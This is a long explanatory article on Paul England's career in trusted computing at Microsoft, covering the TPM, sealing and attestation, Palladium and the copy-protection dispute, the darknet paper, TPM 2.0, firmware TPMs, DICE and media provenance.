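# Paul England: from trusted computing at Microsoft to media provenance

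## England's career in outline and the ideas behind it

Paul England is a computer security engineer who worked at Microsoft for more than two decades, most recently as a distinguished engineer in Microsoft Research. England's main field is trusted computing, which uses hardware and software to let a machine identify the code it runs, keep secrets for that code, and prove its identity to others. A central product is the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security processor that holds keys and records measurements of the software a computer has started. England contributed to the design of the first TPM and led the team that developed the current version, according to the committee biographies in the National Academies' *Cyber Hard Problems* (2025).

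England later worked on how viewers can tell where a video or picture came from. In 2020 England was first author of a paper on AMP (Authentication of Media via Provenance), a Microsoft prototype for attaching signed records of origin to media. Microsoft then co-founded the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which publishes an open standard for such records.

Deepfakes connect England's work on trusted computing with his work on media provenance. A deepfake is AI-made or AI-altered media that passes for a recording of something real. Detection software searches a suspect file for traces of forgery. With provenance, a trustworthy camera or publisher signs the genuine file, and the viewer's software checks the signature. The viewer must still decide whether to trust the device that signed it, which is an old problem in trusted computing. *Media Integrity and Authentication*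 (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft study with England among its twelve authors, concluded that a conventional camera working offline cannot give high-confidence provenance. It called for secure enclaves inside the camera. These are walled-off areas of a processor whose contents the rest of the machine cannot read or change, and England had worked on them long before they were wanted for photography.

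### From physics to Microsoft

England has a doctorate in condensed matter physics, the study of solids and liquids, from Imperial College London. The US National Academies give the subject and college in several biographies of him, but not the year.

England probably worked next at Bell Communications Research (Bellcore), a New Jersey laboratory that served the American regional telephone companies. In May 1996 a Paul England at Bellcore presented a system for putting live and stored video on the Web. *RAVE* (England, Allen and Underwood, 1996) described server software that ran on both ends of a connection, so that any Web user could send video as well as receive it. The three built a video library, a video mail system and a conferencing tool with it. A patent database lists one Bellcore patent, and one from Telcordia (Bellcore's later name), under the same inventor as the Microsoft patents.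 But such databases can confuse people who share a name, and none of England's official biographies mentions Bellcore.

England's arrival at Microsoft has no firm date either. A *Newsweek* article by Steven Levy, which Johnson (2002) copied to a mailing list in *Here It Is*, placed England there as a researcher around 1997. Peter Biddle, then Microsoft's liaison to the makers of DVD drives, was looking for an answer to Hollywood's fear of digital copying. He joined England and another researcher, John Manferdelli, and the three began an unofficial project to build protected storage into Windows. The project started from digital rights management (DRM), technology that enforces a seller's rules on how a buyer may use or copy digital content. If the Bellcore author and the Microsoft researcher are one person, he moved between the spring of 1996 and about the end of 1997.

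England's titles at Microsoft are easier to confirm than their dates. Three National Academies biographies list England as a distinguished engineer, a senior technical rank, and two of them also describe England as managing a team of researchers and engineers in Microsoft Research. An undated biography for the Engineering Research Visioning Alliance describes England as leading a Microsoft Research security team. Writers sometimes call England a director at Microsoft Research, but none of these biographies includes that title or gives a year for any promotion.

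England's latest known position is as a principal at Datica Research, according to *Cyber Hard Problems*. Manferdelli, who chaired the *Cyber Hard Problems* committee on which England sat, is also a principal at Datica, so the two were colleagues again nearly thirty years after the Windows project began.

Some other records still list England at Microsoft. The membership list of the National Academies' *Forum on Cyber Resilience* describes England as a distinguished engineer there. Another member's entry mentions a job that ended in September 2025, so the list was edited after that month. But England's entry matches the 2025 biography almost word for word, except for the employer, and looks like an older text that nobody revised. In January 2026, Young and colleagues also put all twelve names, including England's, under the single heading "Microsoft". Their study ran for several months of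 2025, so England may have contributed before leaving, or from outside.

England most likely left Microsoft between November 2022 and 2025. The Trusted Computing Group (2022), the industry body that publishes the TPM specifications, still described England as "of Microsoft" that November, and *Cyber Hard Problems*, published in 2025, describes the Microsoft post as a former one. England's GitHub profile has the line "Leading Microsoft's hardware-based security work", but it is undated and may not be current, so it does not narrow the range. No public statement of the date or the reason has turned up.

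### Honours and patents

Members of the National Academy of Engineering elected England to join them in 2019. The year comes from his undated biography for the National Academies' *Assessment of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) Information Technology*, a review of a US government laboratory by a panel he served on. According to Microsoft's *Paul England elected to National Academy of Engineering*, he was chosen for defining the hardware foundations of secure computing (the TPM and secure enclaves) "and for conceiving the darknet". In a 2002 paper, England and three Microsoft colleagues used "darknet" to mean the networks, of any kind, through which people share copied films, music and software. People now use the word for hidden websites, often criminal ones.

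In November 2022 the Trusted Computing Group gave England its highest honour, the Frank Molsberry Distinguished Service Award, for a substantial body of work over a long period. Jim Hatfield, a specialist in computer storage, received the same award that year. The group credited England with introducing three concepts to the original TPM specification:

- attestation, a signed statement from a device that tells a remote party which software it is running;
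- sealing, encryption that lets only a named program on the same machine read a secret;
- platform configuration registers, the slots inside a TPM where it records what software has started.

It also credited England with leading the Microsoft team that delivered TPM 2.0 and developing the concept of DICE (Device Identifier Composition Engine), a scheme that gives very small devices their own identity.

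This goes further than the National Academies' biographies, which say only that England "contributed to" the first TPM. The difference matters because many companies worked on that specification, and an award announcement may not divide credit carefully. However, the Trusted Computing Group published the specification and had reason to know who had contributed what. ERVA's biography and two of the National Academies' share whole phrases, including the claim that England "led or contributed to" many of the industry's hardware security innovations. They probably go back to one original, so having several biographies does not settle the matter.

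Patents give a rougher measure. Patent Leaderboard's *Paul England* lists 143 US patents up to the end of 2025, 139 of them assigned to Microsoft. Two others are assigned to Dixie Consumer Products, a maker of paper cups and plates, and are very likely by a namesake. England's total is best given as "about 140", and even that assumes the Microsoft patents are all by the same person.

Of the 143 patents, 88 date from 2006 to 2010, with a peak of 23 in 2009. Patent offices usually take several years to grant an application, so much of that work probably dates from the early 2000s, when Microsoft was trying to build trusted computing into Windows. The two newest patents, from September 2024 and March 2025, are both about media provenance. England is the sole inventor on only one of the 25 most recent patents, which is about "device health tickets". Dennis Mattoon, a Microsoft engineer who won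 a leadership award from the Trusted Computing Group on the same evening in 2022, is a co-inventor on eight of the 25.

### Hashes, signatures, certificates and roots of trust

England's work on trusted computing and his work on media provenance use the same small set of cryptographic tools. Suppose a newspaper publishes the statement "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog", with no full stop, and other websites copy it. A reader who finds it on one of those sites wants to know whether the newspaper published those words.

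The newspaper first applies a **cryptographic hash**, a function that turns a file of any length into a number of fixed length and always gives the same number for the same file. SHA-256, a common one, produces 256 bits, which programmers usually write as 64 characters from 0–9 and a–f. For the newspaper's sentence, the result begins d7a8fbb3. Adding a full stop at the end produces a result that begins ef537f25 and has no visible relation to the first.

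There are infinitely many possible files but only 2^256 possible hashes, so some files must share a hash. The function is cryptographic because nobody can, in practice, find two such files or build a new file to match an existing hash. A hash can therefore serve as a name for a file. In trusted computing, the file is usually a program, and its hash is its code identity.

Young and colleagues call this exact matching "hard hashing". They distinguish it from "soft hashing", which finds similar files, so a picture can still match after someone resizes it. Soft hashing can also match two unrelated pictures, so they rule it out as a basis for high-confidence results.

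A hash alone will not help the reader much, because anyone who alters the sentence can calculate a new hash and post that beside it. The newspaper needs a **digital signature**, a value that only it can produce and anyone can check. To make one, the newspaper uses a pair of related numbers called keys. It keeps the private key secret and hands out the public key.

The RSA method works even with tiny numbers. In this example, the public key is the pair 33 and 7, and the private key is 3. To keep the arithmetic short, we use only the first character of the hash, d, which stands for 13.

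1. To sign, the newspaper raises 13 to the power of its private key: 13 × 13 × 13 = 2,197. It divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 19. That is the signature.
2. To check, the reader's software raises 19 to the seventh power, which gives 893,871,739, and divides by 33. The remainder is 13.
3. The software also hashes the sentence it received. If the sentence is intact, the hash begins with d, or 13, and the two numbers agree. With the extra full stop the hash begins with e, or 14, and the check fails.

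The toy version is useless as protection, because one altered sentence in sixteen would pass by chance and anyone can factor 33 into 3 × 11 and work out the private key. Real systems sign the whole hash, and common RSA keys replace 33 with a number of more than 600 digits, which is impractical to factor.

A valid signature shows only that someone with the private key signed exactly this file. If the newspaper signed a false sentence, the signature would still verify. Young and colleagues point out that valid provenance likewise does not prove that media content is true, and that how much viewers should believe it depends on how much they trust the signer.

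The example doesn't explain how the reader knows that 33 and 7 are the newspaper's key. An impostor could make a new pair of keys, sign a forged sentence and attach the newspaper's name. A certificate deals with this problem. It is a short file that names a key's owner, signed by a certificate authority, which is an organisation that has checked the claim. The authority's own key also needs a certificate, which comes from a higher authority, and this forms a **certificate chain**. The reader's software checks the sentence with the newspaper's key, the newspaper's certificate with the authority's key, and the authority's certificate with the key of the authority above it. It stops at a root certificate, which it accepts without further proof because the software's maker put it on a list in advance.

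Microsoft Research's *Provenance for Trustworthy Digital Media* explains that C2PA signatures rely on X.509 certificates. For news, the International Press Telecommunications Council also maintains a separate list of verified publishers. The weak point is human checking. Young and colleagues write that an attacker cannot forge a newspaper's signature but can sign with a certificate that appears to belong to the newspaper, which works if the people running the trust list don't catch it.

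The chain also depends on the machines at both ends. If a virus on the newspaper's computer copies the private key, the virus's author can sign anything in the newspaper's name, and every certificate will still be valid. A virus on the reader's computer can display "verified" even if the signature is invalid. A second program could check the first for tampering, but then something has to check the second. The series has to end in a **root of trust**, a small component, usually hardware, that every later security check relies on to work correctly. Engineers prefer hardware because malicious software has a harder time changing a chip than changing another program, and they keep the component small to improve their chances of getting it right. The TPM is one such component.

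## Sealed storage, attestation and the dispute over copy protection

A root of trust is a tiny part of a PC, and almost everything else is harder to trust. In 2003 England and four Microsoft colleagues, Butler Lampson, John Manferdelli, Marcus Peinado and Bryan Willman, described the problem in *A Trusted Open Platform*. Anyone can write software for a PC or sell a device that plugs into one, so its operating system accumulates millions of lines of code from many companies. One mistake or hidden back door in that code can defeat the machine's passwords and file permissions. A game with such a flaw can read a company's documents, and a bank cannot tell whether a payment was ordered by its customer or by a virus.

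Set-top boxes and game consoles avoid much of this by refusing to run unapproved software. The five engineers wanted to keep the PC open, so they proposed letting any program run, but identifying each one and using its identity to decide what it may read. They called this **authenticated operation**.

### Seal, Unseal and Quote

A program's code identity is normally its hash, so if a virus changes one bit of a home finance program, the program loses whatever access it had. Some programs need a broader definition. An interpreter's behavior depends on the script it runs, so the hash has to cover both.

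Suppose the finance program wants to keep a bank password on the hard disk. It calls a function named Seal and supplies the password and the identity of the program that may read it later, which is usually its own. The system adds the identity of the program that made the call. It then encrypts all three with a key K that belongs to this machine alone:

sealed data = Encrypt_K(secret, permitted reader, sealer)

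To get the password back, the program passes the sealed data to Unseal, which works in three steps:

1. It decrypts the data with K and checks that nobody has altered it and that it came from a Seal call on this machine.
2. It compares the identity of the program now asking with the identity of the permitted reader.
3. If they match, it returns the password and the sealer's identity. Otherwise it returns an error.

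The sealer's identity matters because any program can call Seal. A virus could seal an encryption key of its own choosing and name the finance program as the reader. If the finance program used that key to encrypt its accounts, the virus's author could read them.

Sealing works within one machine. For a bank at the other end of a network, the paper offers attestation through a function called Quote. The machine holds a private signing key, and a certificate vouches for the matching public key. Quote joins a piece of text from the program to the program's code identity and signs the result:

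quote = Sign(text ‖ code identity)

The symbol ‖ means "followed by". The bank checks the signature and the certificate, then decides whether it accepts a program with that identity. To stop an attacker from recording a valid quote and sending it again later, the bank can first issue a random number that must appear in the text. The bank can learn from a valid quote which program is running, but not whether the program has bugs.

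### Measuring a machine as it starts

An operating system can hash an application before starting it, but something else has to hash the operating system, and in this design the hardware does. The hardware also provides Seal and Quote to the operating system, which provides its own versions to applications. The five engineers expected a cheap security processor to perform these hardware functions and named the next version of the TPM as a candidate.

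A computer starts in stages, with each program loading the next, so one register has to summarise a whole sequence. A Microsoft patent filed in 1999 by England, DeTreville and Lampson, *Digital rights management operating system*, describes a way to do this, and the TPM's platform configuration registers follow the same rule:

new value = H(old value ‖ measurement)

H is a hash function, and the measurement is the hash of the program about to run. Software can add a measurement to the register but cannot set it to a value of its choice.

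In a toy version, H treats its input as a four-digit number, divides it by 83 and keeps the remainder as two digits. The register starts at 00. The boot loader, a small program that loads the operating system, has the measurement 91, and the kernel, the core of the operating system, has 27.

| Step | Original boot loader | Changed boot loader |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware measures the loader, then runs it | H(0091) = 08 | H(0092) = 09 |
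| Loader measures the kernel, then runs it | H(0827) = 80 | H(0927) = 14 |

The kernel is the same in both columns, but the register ends at 14 instead of 80, so the TPM will not release a secret sealed to 80. The changed loader cannot remove its own entry, because the firmware recorded it before the loader ran. It can still report a false value for the kernel, and with a hash this weak, it can get the secret that way. If it reports 10 instead of 27, the register ends at 80, because H(0910) is also 80. With a real hash, finding such a number is impractical.

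The patent pairs the register with a log that lists each component by name. Anyone who receives both can recalculate the register's value from the log and see whether somebody has edited the list.

### Palladium and the problem of updates

Knowing exactly which tens of millions of lines of Windows are running does not make them trustworthy. Microsoft's answer was the Next-Generation Secure Computing Base (NGSCB), which it called Palladium until January 2003. A thin layer of software would divide the PC in two. Windows, its device drivers and its ordinary programs would run on one side, and a small kernel called the **nexus** would run programs that handled secrets on the other. The layer would stop Windows from reading the nexus's memory, so a virus that had taken over Windows still could not read a bank password kept there. The nexus could start while Windows was already running, so nobody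 had to trust the PC's start-up firmware either.

Because the nexus is identified by its hash, an update that changes even one bit gives it an unrelated identity, and the new version cannot open anything the old one sealed. *A Trusted Open Platform* therefore has the old version reseal its secrets, or a single master secret that protects the rest, to the new version's hash. In one method, an administrator types in the new hash. In another, the update comes with a signed statement of the hash, and the old version checks the signature using a public key that each version contains.

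The signed method is convenient, but it lets whoever holds the signing key, who would usually be the software's maker, choose the next program to receive every secret on the machine. Critics of trusted computing objected to this sort of shift in control from a PC's owner to outside companies.

### Protecting a machine from its owner

The critics could find support in England's own patents. *Digital rights management operating system* begins by warning that piracy of books, music and video could put publishers out of business. It says that "the legitimate user of a computer can be an adversary" of the company supplying the content. In the system it describes, a film seller asks a customer's PC to identify its processor, operating system and player. If the seller accepts the answers, it sends the film with a licence that may limit, for example, the number of viewings.

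The operating system then has to protect the film from the user. If the user tries to load a debugger, which could copy the film from memory, the system can refuse, or it can close the player, erase the film from memory and give up its trusted identity before loading the debugger. It also keeps a clock that the user cannot turn back to extend a rental.

A companion patent, *Loading and identifying a digital rights management operating system* (DeTreville, England and Lampson, 2001), covers how such a system gets its identity from the components it loads. The US patent office granted both in December 2001. Steven Bellovin, a security researcher at AT&T, wrote in *MS Patent for DRM OS* (2001) that his first reaction was to yawn, but "it didn't seem funny any more" when he thought of the SSCA, a proposed US law to require copy protection in digital devices.

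It is less clear how directly these patents led to Palladium. According to a mailing-list post by John Young (2002), *Microsoft's Second DRM Patent*, DeTreville said that neither he nor Lampson, unlike England, was a Palladium programmer, and referred to a different patent as the basis for Palladium. But England worked on both the patents and Palladium, and their methods clearly overlap. In each, a hash identifies the software, the hardware signs that identity, and a remote company decides what to release.

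Ross Anderson, a security researcher at Cambridge, argued in *‘Trusted Computing’ Frequently Asked Questions* (2003) that the technology would pass control of a PC from its owner to whoever wrote its software. He thought copy protection was the original motive, but that Microsoft stood to gain more from locking in customers. In his example, a law firm with protected documents from a thousand clients would need permission from every one of them to change word processors. He also feared censorship, because a court could order a software company to make its programs delete a document wherever it was stored.

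Richard Stallman, who founded the free software movement, proposed calling trusted computing "treacherous computing". In his 2002 essay *Can You Trust Your Computer?*, he warned that some versions might stop free operating systems from running.

*A Trusted Open Platform* answers that last fear. NGSCB hardware would start any operating system, and programs would not need a central authority's approval. Every new feature would be opt-in, and users could seal their own secrets without ever using attestation. They could also choose who received an attestation, and use an intermediary to vouch for the machine without identifying it.

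The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital-rights group, accepted much of this but objected to attestation. In *Trusted Computing*, Seth Schoen (2003) called sealed storage ingenious and agreed that nothing in the design prevented people from running the software they liked, but warned that attestation would stop them from lying about which software they used. Some banks at the time claimed to require Microsoft's browser, and customers got round this by setting another browser to identify itself as Microsoft's. Customers could decline to attest, but the bank could then refuse to serve them.

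I don't think the opt-in defence answers this well, because it protects owners only as long as the companies they depend on don't require them to opt in. David Safford of IBM Research made a different defence in *tcpa rebuttal*. Safford thought DRM was "stupid" but considered it absurd to condemn a general tool because someone could run a bad application on it, and compared the critics to governments that wanted to ban encryption because terrorists might use it. The comparison is only partly fair because, unlike attestation, encryption doesn't normally give a stranger evidence about what its user has installed.

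Schoen proposed a fix called Owner Override, which would let an owner sitting at the machine make it attest to software it was not running. A virus could not do this, so a bank could still detect changes a virus had made to a customer's software without the customer's knowledge, but it would no longer learn about changes the customer had made on purpose. Schoen acknowledged that game companies could not then use attestation to catch cheats, and that nobody could safely send a calculation to a computer whose owner they distrusted. The disagreement was therefore about whether a distant company should ever be able to rely on a PC against its owner's wishes.

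### What became of Palladium

Palladium protected only programs written specially for its nexus. In May 2004 CRN's *Microsoft Shelves NGSCB Project As NX Moves To Center Stage* reported that Microsoft was dropping the project. According to Mario Juarez, a Microsoft product manager, the reason was that customers and software companies did not want to rewrite their applications. That same week, in eWeek's *Microsoft: Palladium Is Still Alive and Kicking* (2004), Juarez said the project was "alive and kicking", though he agreed that Microsoft was reworking it so that existing programs could benefit. Neither report gives the public criticism as a cause.

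A year later Microsoft confirmed to IT World Canada that it had postponed most of NGSCB and that only a small part would appear in the next Windows. That part was BitLocker, which came with Windows Vista in 2006. BitLocker encrypts the disk and can use a TPM to withhold the key if the start-up software has changed. It is a form of sealed storage, the feature of the plan that Schoen had praised.

The critics' forecasts were partly right. Anderson thought that by 2008 owners might find the consequences of turning trusted computing off intolerable, but this did not happen on PCs. In a 2015 postscript, Stallman called the TPM "a total failure" as a platform for attestation in the service of DRM and judged the chips then in PCs harmless. He withdrew that reassurance in a 2022 postscript because the later TPM 2.0 chip could support both attestation and DRM. He also cited a Google service that checks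 whether a phone runs an official version of Android. Some banking apps use this service and do not work on GrapheneOS, a modified version of Android. This closely resembles Schoen's example of the bank and the browser, although the technology is Google's, not England's.

### The darknet paper

On 18 November 2002, with Palladium still in development, Peter Biddle presented a paper with England, Peinado and Willman at a workshop on DRM in Washington. *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution* argued that copy protection would not stop people from sharing films and music. It rests on three assumptions:

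1. Some users will be able to copy any object that a seller distributes widely.
2. Users will copy it if they can and if it interests them.
3. Fast connections link the users.

The first assumption holds if even one person breaks the protection. Suppose a million people buy a protected film and each has a one in 100,000 chance of breaking the protection, independently of the others. The chance that all of them fail is 0.99999^1,000,000, or about one in 22,000. If the second and third assumptions also hold, a single unprotected copy then spreads to everybody else, including people who could never have broken the protection themselves.

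Biddle and colleagues also considered whether lawsuits could shut down the networks. Lawsuits had removed the early music websites and crippled Napster, the first popular file-sharing service, because each depended on a central server. Gnutella, a later network, was designed without one, but most of its users took files without offering any, so a small number of machines supplied most of the files and made good targets for a lawsuit. If the big networks were shut down, however, people would share among friends, as they had once done with cassettes. A student might belong to separate groups at college, home and work, and popular files would spread between groups through such members. The four expected these groups to be hard to detect and nearly as well stocked as the global networks.

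They called a DRM system "BOBE-weak" (for "break-once, break everywhere") if what someone learns by breaking one player can be used to break all players of that kind. DVD protection was BOBE-weak, and the program that defeated it spread worldwide on websites and even T-shirts. In a BOBE-strong system, each break works on only one machine. Trusted computing offers some of this strength because every PC has its own keys. But the broken machine can still release an unprotected film, and a perfectly efficient darknet would deliver that film to everyone who wanted it, so the strength of the DRM matters only when sharing is slow or patchy.

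Some in the entertainment industry hoped to control the players instead. A **watermark** is an invisible mark inside a picture or recording, and a law could require every player to look for one and refuse to play a marked file without a licence. A bill from the US senator Fritz Hollings was a step in this direction. Biddle and colleagues expected any such scheme to fail, for these reasons:

- **Marks come off.** They knew of no scheme that could survive simple changes to the file. A tougher mark is possible, but the detector then has to search through so many possible distortions that the job soon becomes impractical.
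- **Keys leak.** The detectors typically all share one secret key. Somebody will extract it from a player, and the darknet will distribute it like any other file.
- **Detectors are hard to maintain.** A user can replace a detector made of software. A hardware detector would be useless within days of its release, while its owner would expect to keep it for years.

Buyers also have no reason to want a player with a detector, because it does less than a player without one. A player with ordinary DRM, by contrast, plays both new, licensed films and everything from the darknet. The four viewed fingerprinting, in which the seller hides the buyer's identity in each copy, more favorably. It needs no shared key, though several buyers can average their copies to blur the marks. England did not give up on watermarks, and AMP later used them for a purpose other than policing copies.

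The paper argued that a protected song is less useful than a pirated one, so a shop would probably earn more by selling songs without protection and competing on price and convenience. LWN's *Microsoft examines the Darknet* said there was little new in the argument but that people were listening because it came from Microsoft. A footnote in the paper said that its opinions were not necessarily the company's. Ten years later Biddle told Ars Technica that the paper had almost got him fired.

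This paper strongly suggests that England, Peinado and Willman did not expect Palladium to end the copying of films and songs. All three repeated the point in *A Trusted Open Platform*, which tells sellers of mass-market entertainment to assume that some customers will get round the protection. The design of NGSCB also fits this view, because its hardware did not have to resist physical tampering, and the person best placed to tamper with a PC is its owner, whom DRM has to defeat. In June 2004 Cory Doctorow of the Electronic Frontier Foundation cited the darknet paper in his *Microsoft Research DRM talk*, given at the company, to argue against anyone who hoped that NGSCB could rescue copy protection.

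The paper is a weaker defence against the charge that trusted computing at Microsoft grew out of DRM. The patents explicitly link the two, and the project began with Hollywood's worries about DVDs. England may have changed his mind between 1999 and 2002, or doubted DRM even while helping to patent it. I have found no statement from him that settles this.

The darknet argument also does little to answer the fear of lock-in. One leaked copy ruins the protection on a hit song because millions of people want the same song. The darknet paper excludes military, industrial and personal secrets, which few people share, but *A Trusted Open Platform* lists control over documents and e-mail sent to others among the uses of NGSCB. A file-sharing network would not help the law firm in Anderson's example, because the firm needs to open its own files.

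## TPM 2.0, device identity and recovery after an attack

The TPM got a bad reputation from the dispute over copy protection and from an unsophisticated attack that worked against version 1.1. By 2016, however, *fTPM* (Raj, Saroiu and colleagues, 2016) described it as a mainstream part of many laptops and desktops. Windows used it for BitLocker, and Chrome OS used it to slow down password guessing and to stop attackers from reinstalling old software with known security holes.

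### TPM 2.0

Raj and colleagues give old cryptography as one of two reasons why the TPM needed a new version. TPM 1.2 relied on the hash function SHA-1, which cryptographers had come to consider weak. If an attacker can make a harmless program and a harmful one with the same hash, a TPM cannot distinguish them. TPM 2.0 lets manufacturers replace an algorithm without a redesign of the whole specification. According to the software company wolfSSL in *Hardware vs Firmware TPM*, the Trusted Computing Group is now adding algorithms meant to resist quantum computers in version 1.85 of the specification. However, start-up firmware written for TPM 1.2 does not work with a chip that has only TPM 2.0.

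The other reason was that the TPM 1.2 specification was ambiguous. It described the chip only in English, with no reference program that everyone accepted, and different companies' chips behaved slightly differently. Microsoft says most of the required behavior for TPM 2.0 is written in a subset of the C programming language. A manufacturer can build a TPM from the code in the specification.

TPM 2.0 also allows more flexible rules for using keys. A rule can require both a password and a smart card, or the consent of two people. It can also accept any start-up software that a named authority has approved, instead of requiring one fixed register value. This eases the update problem that Palladium had, although that authority still decides which software gets the secrets.

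Microsoft says it "architected" and edited the TPM 2.0 specification, and the Trusted Computing Group credits England with leading the team that did this work. Other people clearly did much of it. *RIoT* (England, Marochko and colleagues, 2016), a Microsoft report on security for small devices, lists David Wooten and D. Grawrock as the specification's authors. The Trusted Computing Group's biography of Dennis Mattoon lists the reference code among his projects.

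Shared code also spreads mistakes. Because the reference code is part of the specification, a manufacturer can follow it faithfully and still inherit a flaw. Flaws in that code came to light in 2023 and 2025. An update can usually fix such errors, but they count against treating a TPM as a component small enough to get right the first time, though not against the ideas of sealing or attestation. England and colleagues had already called TPMs "complex software systems that need to be field-updated" in *RIoT*.

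The Trusted Computing Group's *TCG PC Client Platform TPM Profile Specification for TPM 2.0* (2025), which sets out what a PC's TPM must do, is still changing and reached a new draft in December 2025. According to an undated Microsoft account, most business PCs and many servers have a TPM 2.0.

### A TPM without a chip

The firmware TPM, or fTPM, runs TPM 2.0 as software on a phone's main processor, so the phone maker doesn't have to pay for a separate security chip. England was sixth of the fifteen Microsoft authors on the *fTPM* paper. He is not among the nine inventors on a related Microsoft patent, *Software-based trusted platform module* (Cox, Linsley and colleagues, 2015).

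The design depends on TrustZone, a feature of many ARM processors. TrustZone divides the processor's work between a "normal world", which runs Windows or another operating system, and a "secure world" with its own memory. The hardware blocks the normal world from reading that memory. But a TPM also needs safe storage, a secure clock and a source of random numbers, which TrustZone alone does not provide.

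Storage was the most serious gap. Suppose a thief steals a tablet that locks after a few wrong PINs. The fTPM keeps an encrypted count of wrong guesses on the tablet's flash storage. Without breaking the encryption, the thief could copy the encrypted data, make some guesses, and put the copy back to reset the count.

Raj and colleagues therefore required a storage controller with a replay-protected area. The controller shares a key with the secure world and counts the writes to this area. Each write must include the current count and a code made with the key. If the count is 41, a genuine write includes 41, and the controller then raises the count to 42. A recorded copy of that write still includes 41, so the controller rejects it.

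The firmware TPM (fTPM) has no access to storage for a short period during start-up, after the firmware has unloaded its storage driver and before Windows has loaded another. A user may have to enter a BitLocker PIN during this period, when the fTPM cannot record wrong guesses, so a thief could guess, restart and guess again. To prevent this, the fTPM sets a flag in storage before the period begins and clears it once storage is available again. If the flag is still set at the next start, the fTPM treats this as an attack and refuses service, typically for several minutes. The same delay affects a legitimate owner whose battery dies during this period.

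To create an RSA key, the fTPM has to search for two large prime numbers. On early tablets this often took more than ten seconds, during which Windows could not run. Raj and colleagues made the fTPM pause regularly, save its progress and return control to Windows, which can then resume the search.

They compared four mobile devices that had an fTPM with three machines that had separate TPM chips, and ran each test ten times. Even the slowest fTPM was faster than the fastest chip, by a factor of 2.4 for decryption and about 15 for sealing, because a phone's processor is much faster than the one in a TPM chip. By 2016 the fTPM was in millions of Windows phones and tablets.

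An fTPM is faster than a separate chip but gives weaker protection against someone who has the device in hand. A separate chip keeps its secrets inside its own package, and an attacker must open the package to read them, which is expensive. An fTPM keeps them in the device's main memory, where an attacker may be able to read them by tapping the connection to the processor or by chilling the memory so that its contents survive a restart. Raj and colleagues excluded attacks on the processor and memory hardware, and attacks that measure power use, from their security claims. The separate chip is also vulnerable at the wires that join it to the processor. On early models, attackers could intercept commands there and send their own.

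### Keys for devices too cheap for a TPM

Either kind of TPM is impractical for a small sensor because it would add noticeably to the cost and power use. A compromised TPM is also hard to recover, because the machine is unlikely to have a second TPM that could help give it new keys. England and five Microsoft colleagues (Andrey Marochko, Dennis Mattoon, Rob Spiger, Stefan Thom and David Wooten) addressed both problems in *RIoT*, which stands for Robust Internet of Things. The hardware part became the industry standard DICE, and Microsoft's page *aka RIoT* now uses that name for the whole family of techniques.

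The hardware needs a secret number of at least 256 bits, different in every device, and a latch. Software can close the latch, but only a reset opens it again. Each time the device starts, this happens:

1. A tiny program that nobody can change reads the device secret.
2. It hashes the first piece of ordinary firmware.
3. It mixes the two into a new, derived secret.
4. It erases its copies of the device secret and closes the latch.
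5. It hands the derived secret to the firmware and starts it.

The mixing uses HMAC, a hash function that takes a key as well as a message:

derived secret = HMAC(device secret, Hash(firmware))

In a toy example, the device secret is 52 and H is the function from the start-up example above, which divides a four-digit number by 83 and keeps the remainder. In the simplest version of the scheme, the manufacturer keeps a copy of the device secret. To check the device, the manufacturer's server sends it a random number, here 46, and the device replies with H(derived secret ‖ 46).

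| Firmware | Its hash | Derived secret | Reply to 46 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 17 | H(5217) = 71 | H(7146) = 08 |
| Altered by an attacker | 64 | H(5264) = 35 | H(3546) = 60 |
| Patched by the manufacturer | 88 | H(5288) = 59 | H(5946) = 53 |

The server expects 08 from the original firmware, so a value of 60 shows that the firmware was altered. The altered firmware cannot calculate 71, because the latch closed before that firmware started. It therefore cannot decrypt anything that the original encrypted with a key made from 71.

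Now suppose the original firmware has a bug and leaks 71. The attacker can impersonate the device until the manufacturer installs the patch and the server stops accepting the old version. The patched firmware gets 59, which the attacker cannot work out from 71 without the device secret. Working back from 71 to 52 is easy with numbers this small, but impractical with a real HMAC. The patch therefore replaces the leaked value without anyone having to visit the device.

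The manufacturer's list of secrets is an obvious target for thieves, so the fuller design replaces it with public keys. The small first layer of firmware never changes, so the key pair it calculates from its derived secret, called the DeviceID, stays the same for the device's whole life. This layer then hashes the main firmware and makes a second key pair, the Alias key, which changes with every update. It uses the private DeviceID key to sign a certificate containing the public Alias key and the main firmware's hash. Finally, it deletes the private DeviceID key and starts the main firmware, which receives the Alias key and the certificate.

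A server that knows the public DeviceID key can check the certificate and then ask the device to sign a random number with the Alias key. Altered firmware also gets a valid certificate, but the certificate contains the hash of the altered firmware. *Device Identity with DICE and RIoT* (2017) drafts a format for such certificates based on X.509 and TLS, the protocol that protects ordinary web traffic. It also notes that a device without the hardware could follow the same protocol in software, with less assurance. England and Aigner wrote the paper with Kevin Kane, Marochko, Mattoon, Spiger, Thom and Greg Zaverucha.

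The scheme identifies the firmware that started, which may not be the code running an hour later. If an attacker exploits a bug in genuine firmware and leaves the stored copy alone, the hash stays the same and the device still passes. A bug in the first layer would be worse, because fixing it changes the DeviceID and the server no longer recognises the device. England and colleagues wanted this layer to be very simple for that reason.

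New keys also bring back the Palladium problem, because patched firmware cannot open data that the old version encrypted. One solution in *RIoT* gives the firmware a key for each version number up to its own. Version 5 receives keys 0 to 5 and can read what version 3 stored. Version 3 never receives key 5, so an attacker cannot reinstall it to read newer data. Whoever issues the updates signs certificates that contain the version numbers. *RIoT* allows this to be the device's owner instead of the manufacturer, but the design doesn't require manufacturers to permit it.

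Microsoft says on an undated page that DICE is one of the basic roots of trust in its Azure data centres and that its Azure service for connected devices supports it. The Trusted Computing Group is still revising the standard and released a new draft of its *DICE Attestation Architecture* (2026) for public comment in July 2026. Neither source gives the number of devices that use DICE.

### Taking back a hijacked device

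A new key doesn't help if the attacker's software blocks the patch. In a data centre, an administrator can override a hijacked server through a second processor with its own network connection. Microsoft's Cyber-Resilient Platform Program aimed to give cheap devices a similar capability, because the data-centre method is too expensive and uses too much power for them. *Cyber-Resilient Platforms Overview* (Marochko, England and colleagues, 2017) describes the program as an industry initiative led by Microsoft, with open-source software and published protocols.

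The most developed result came in *Dominance as a New Trusted Computing Primitive for the Internet of Things* (Xu, Huber and colleagues, 2019). England was fourth of its ten authors, who also included Zhichuang Sun, Marcus Peinado, Sangho Lee, Marochko, Mattoon, Spiger and Thom. A server has "dominance" over a device if it can choose any program and force the device to run it within a limited time, whereas attestation only lets the server learn what the device is running.

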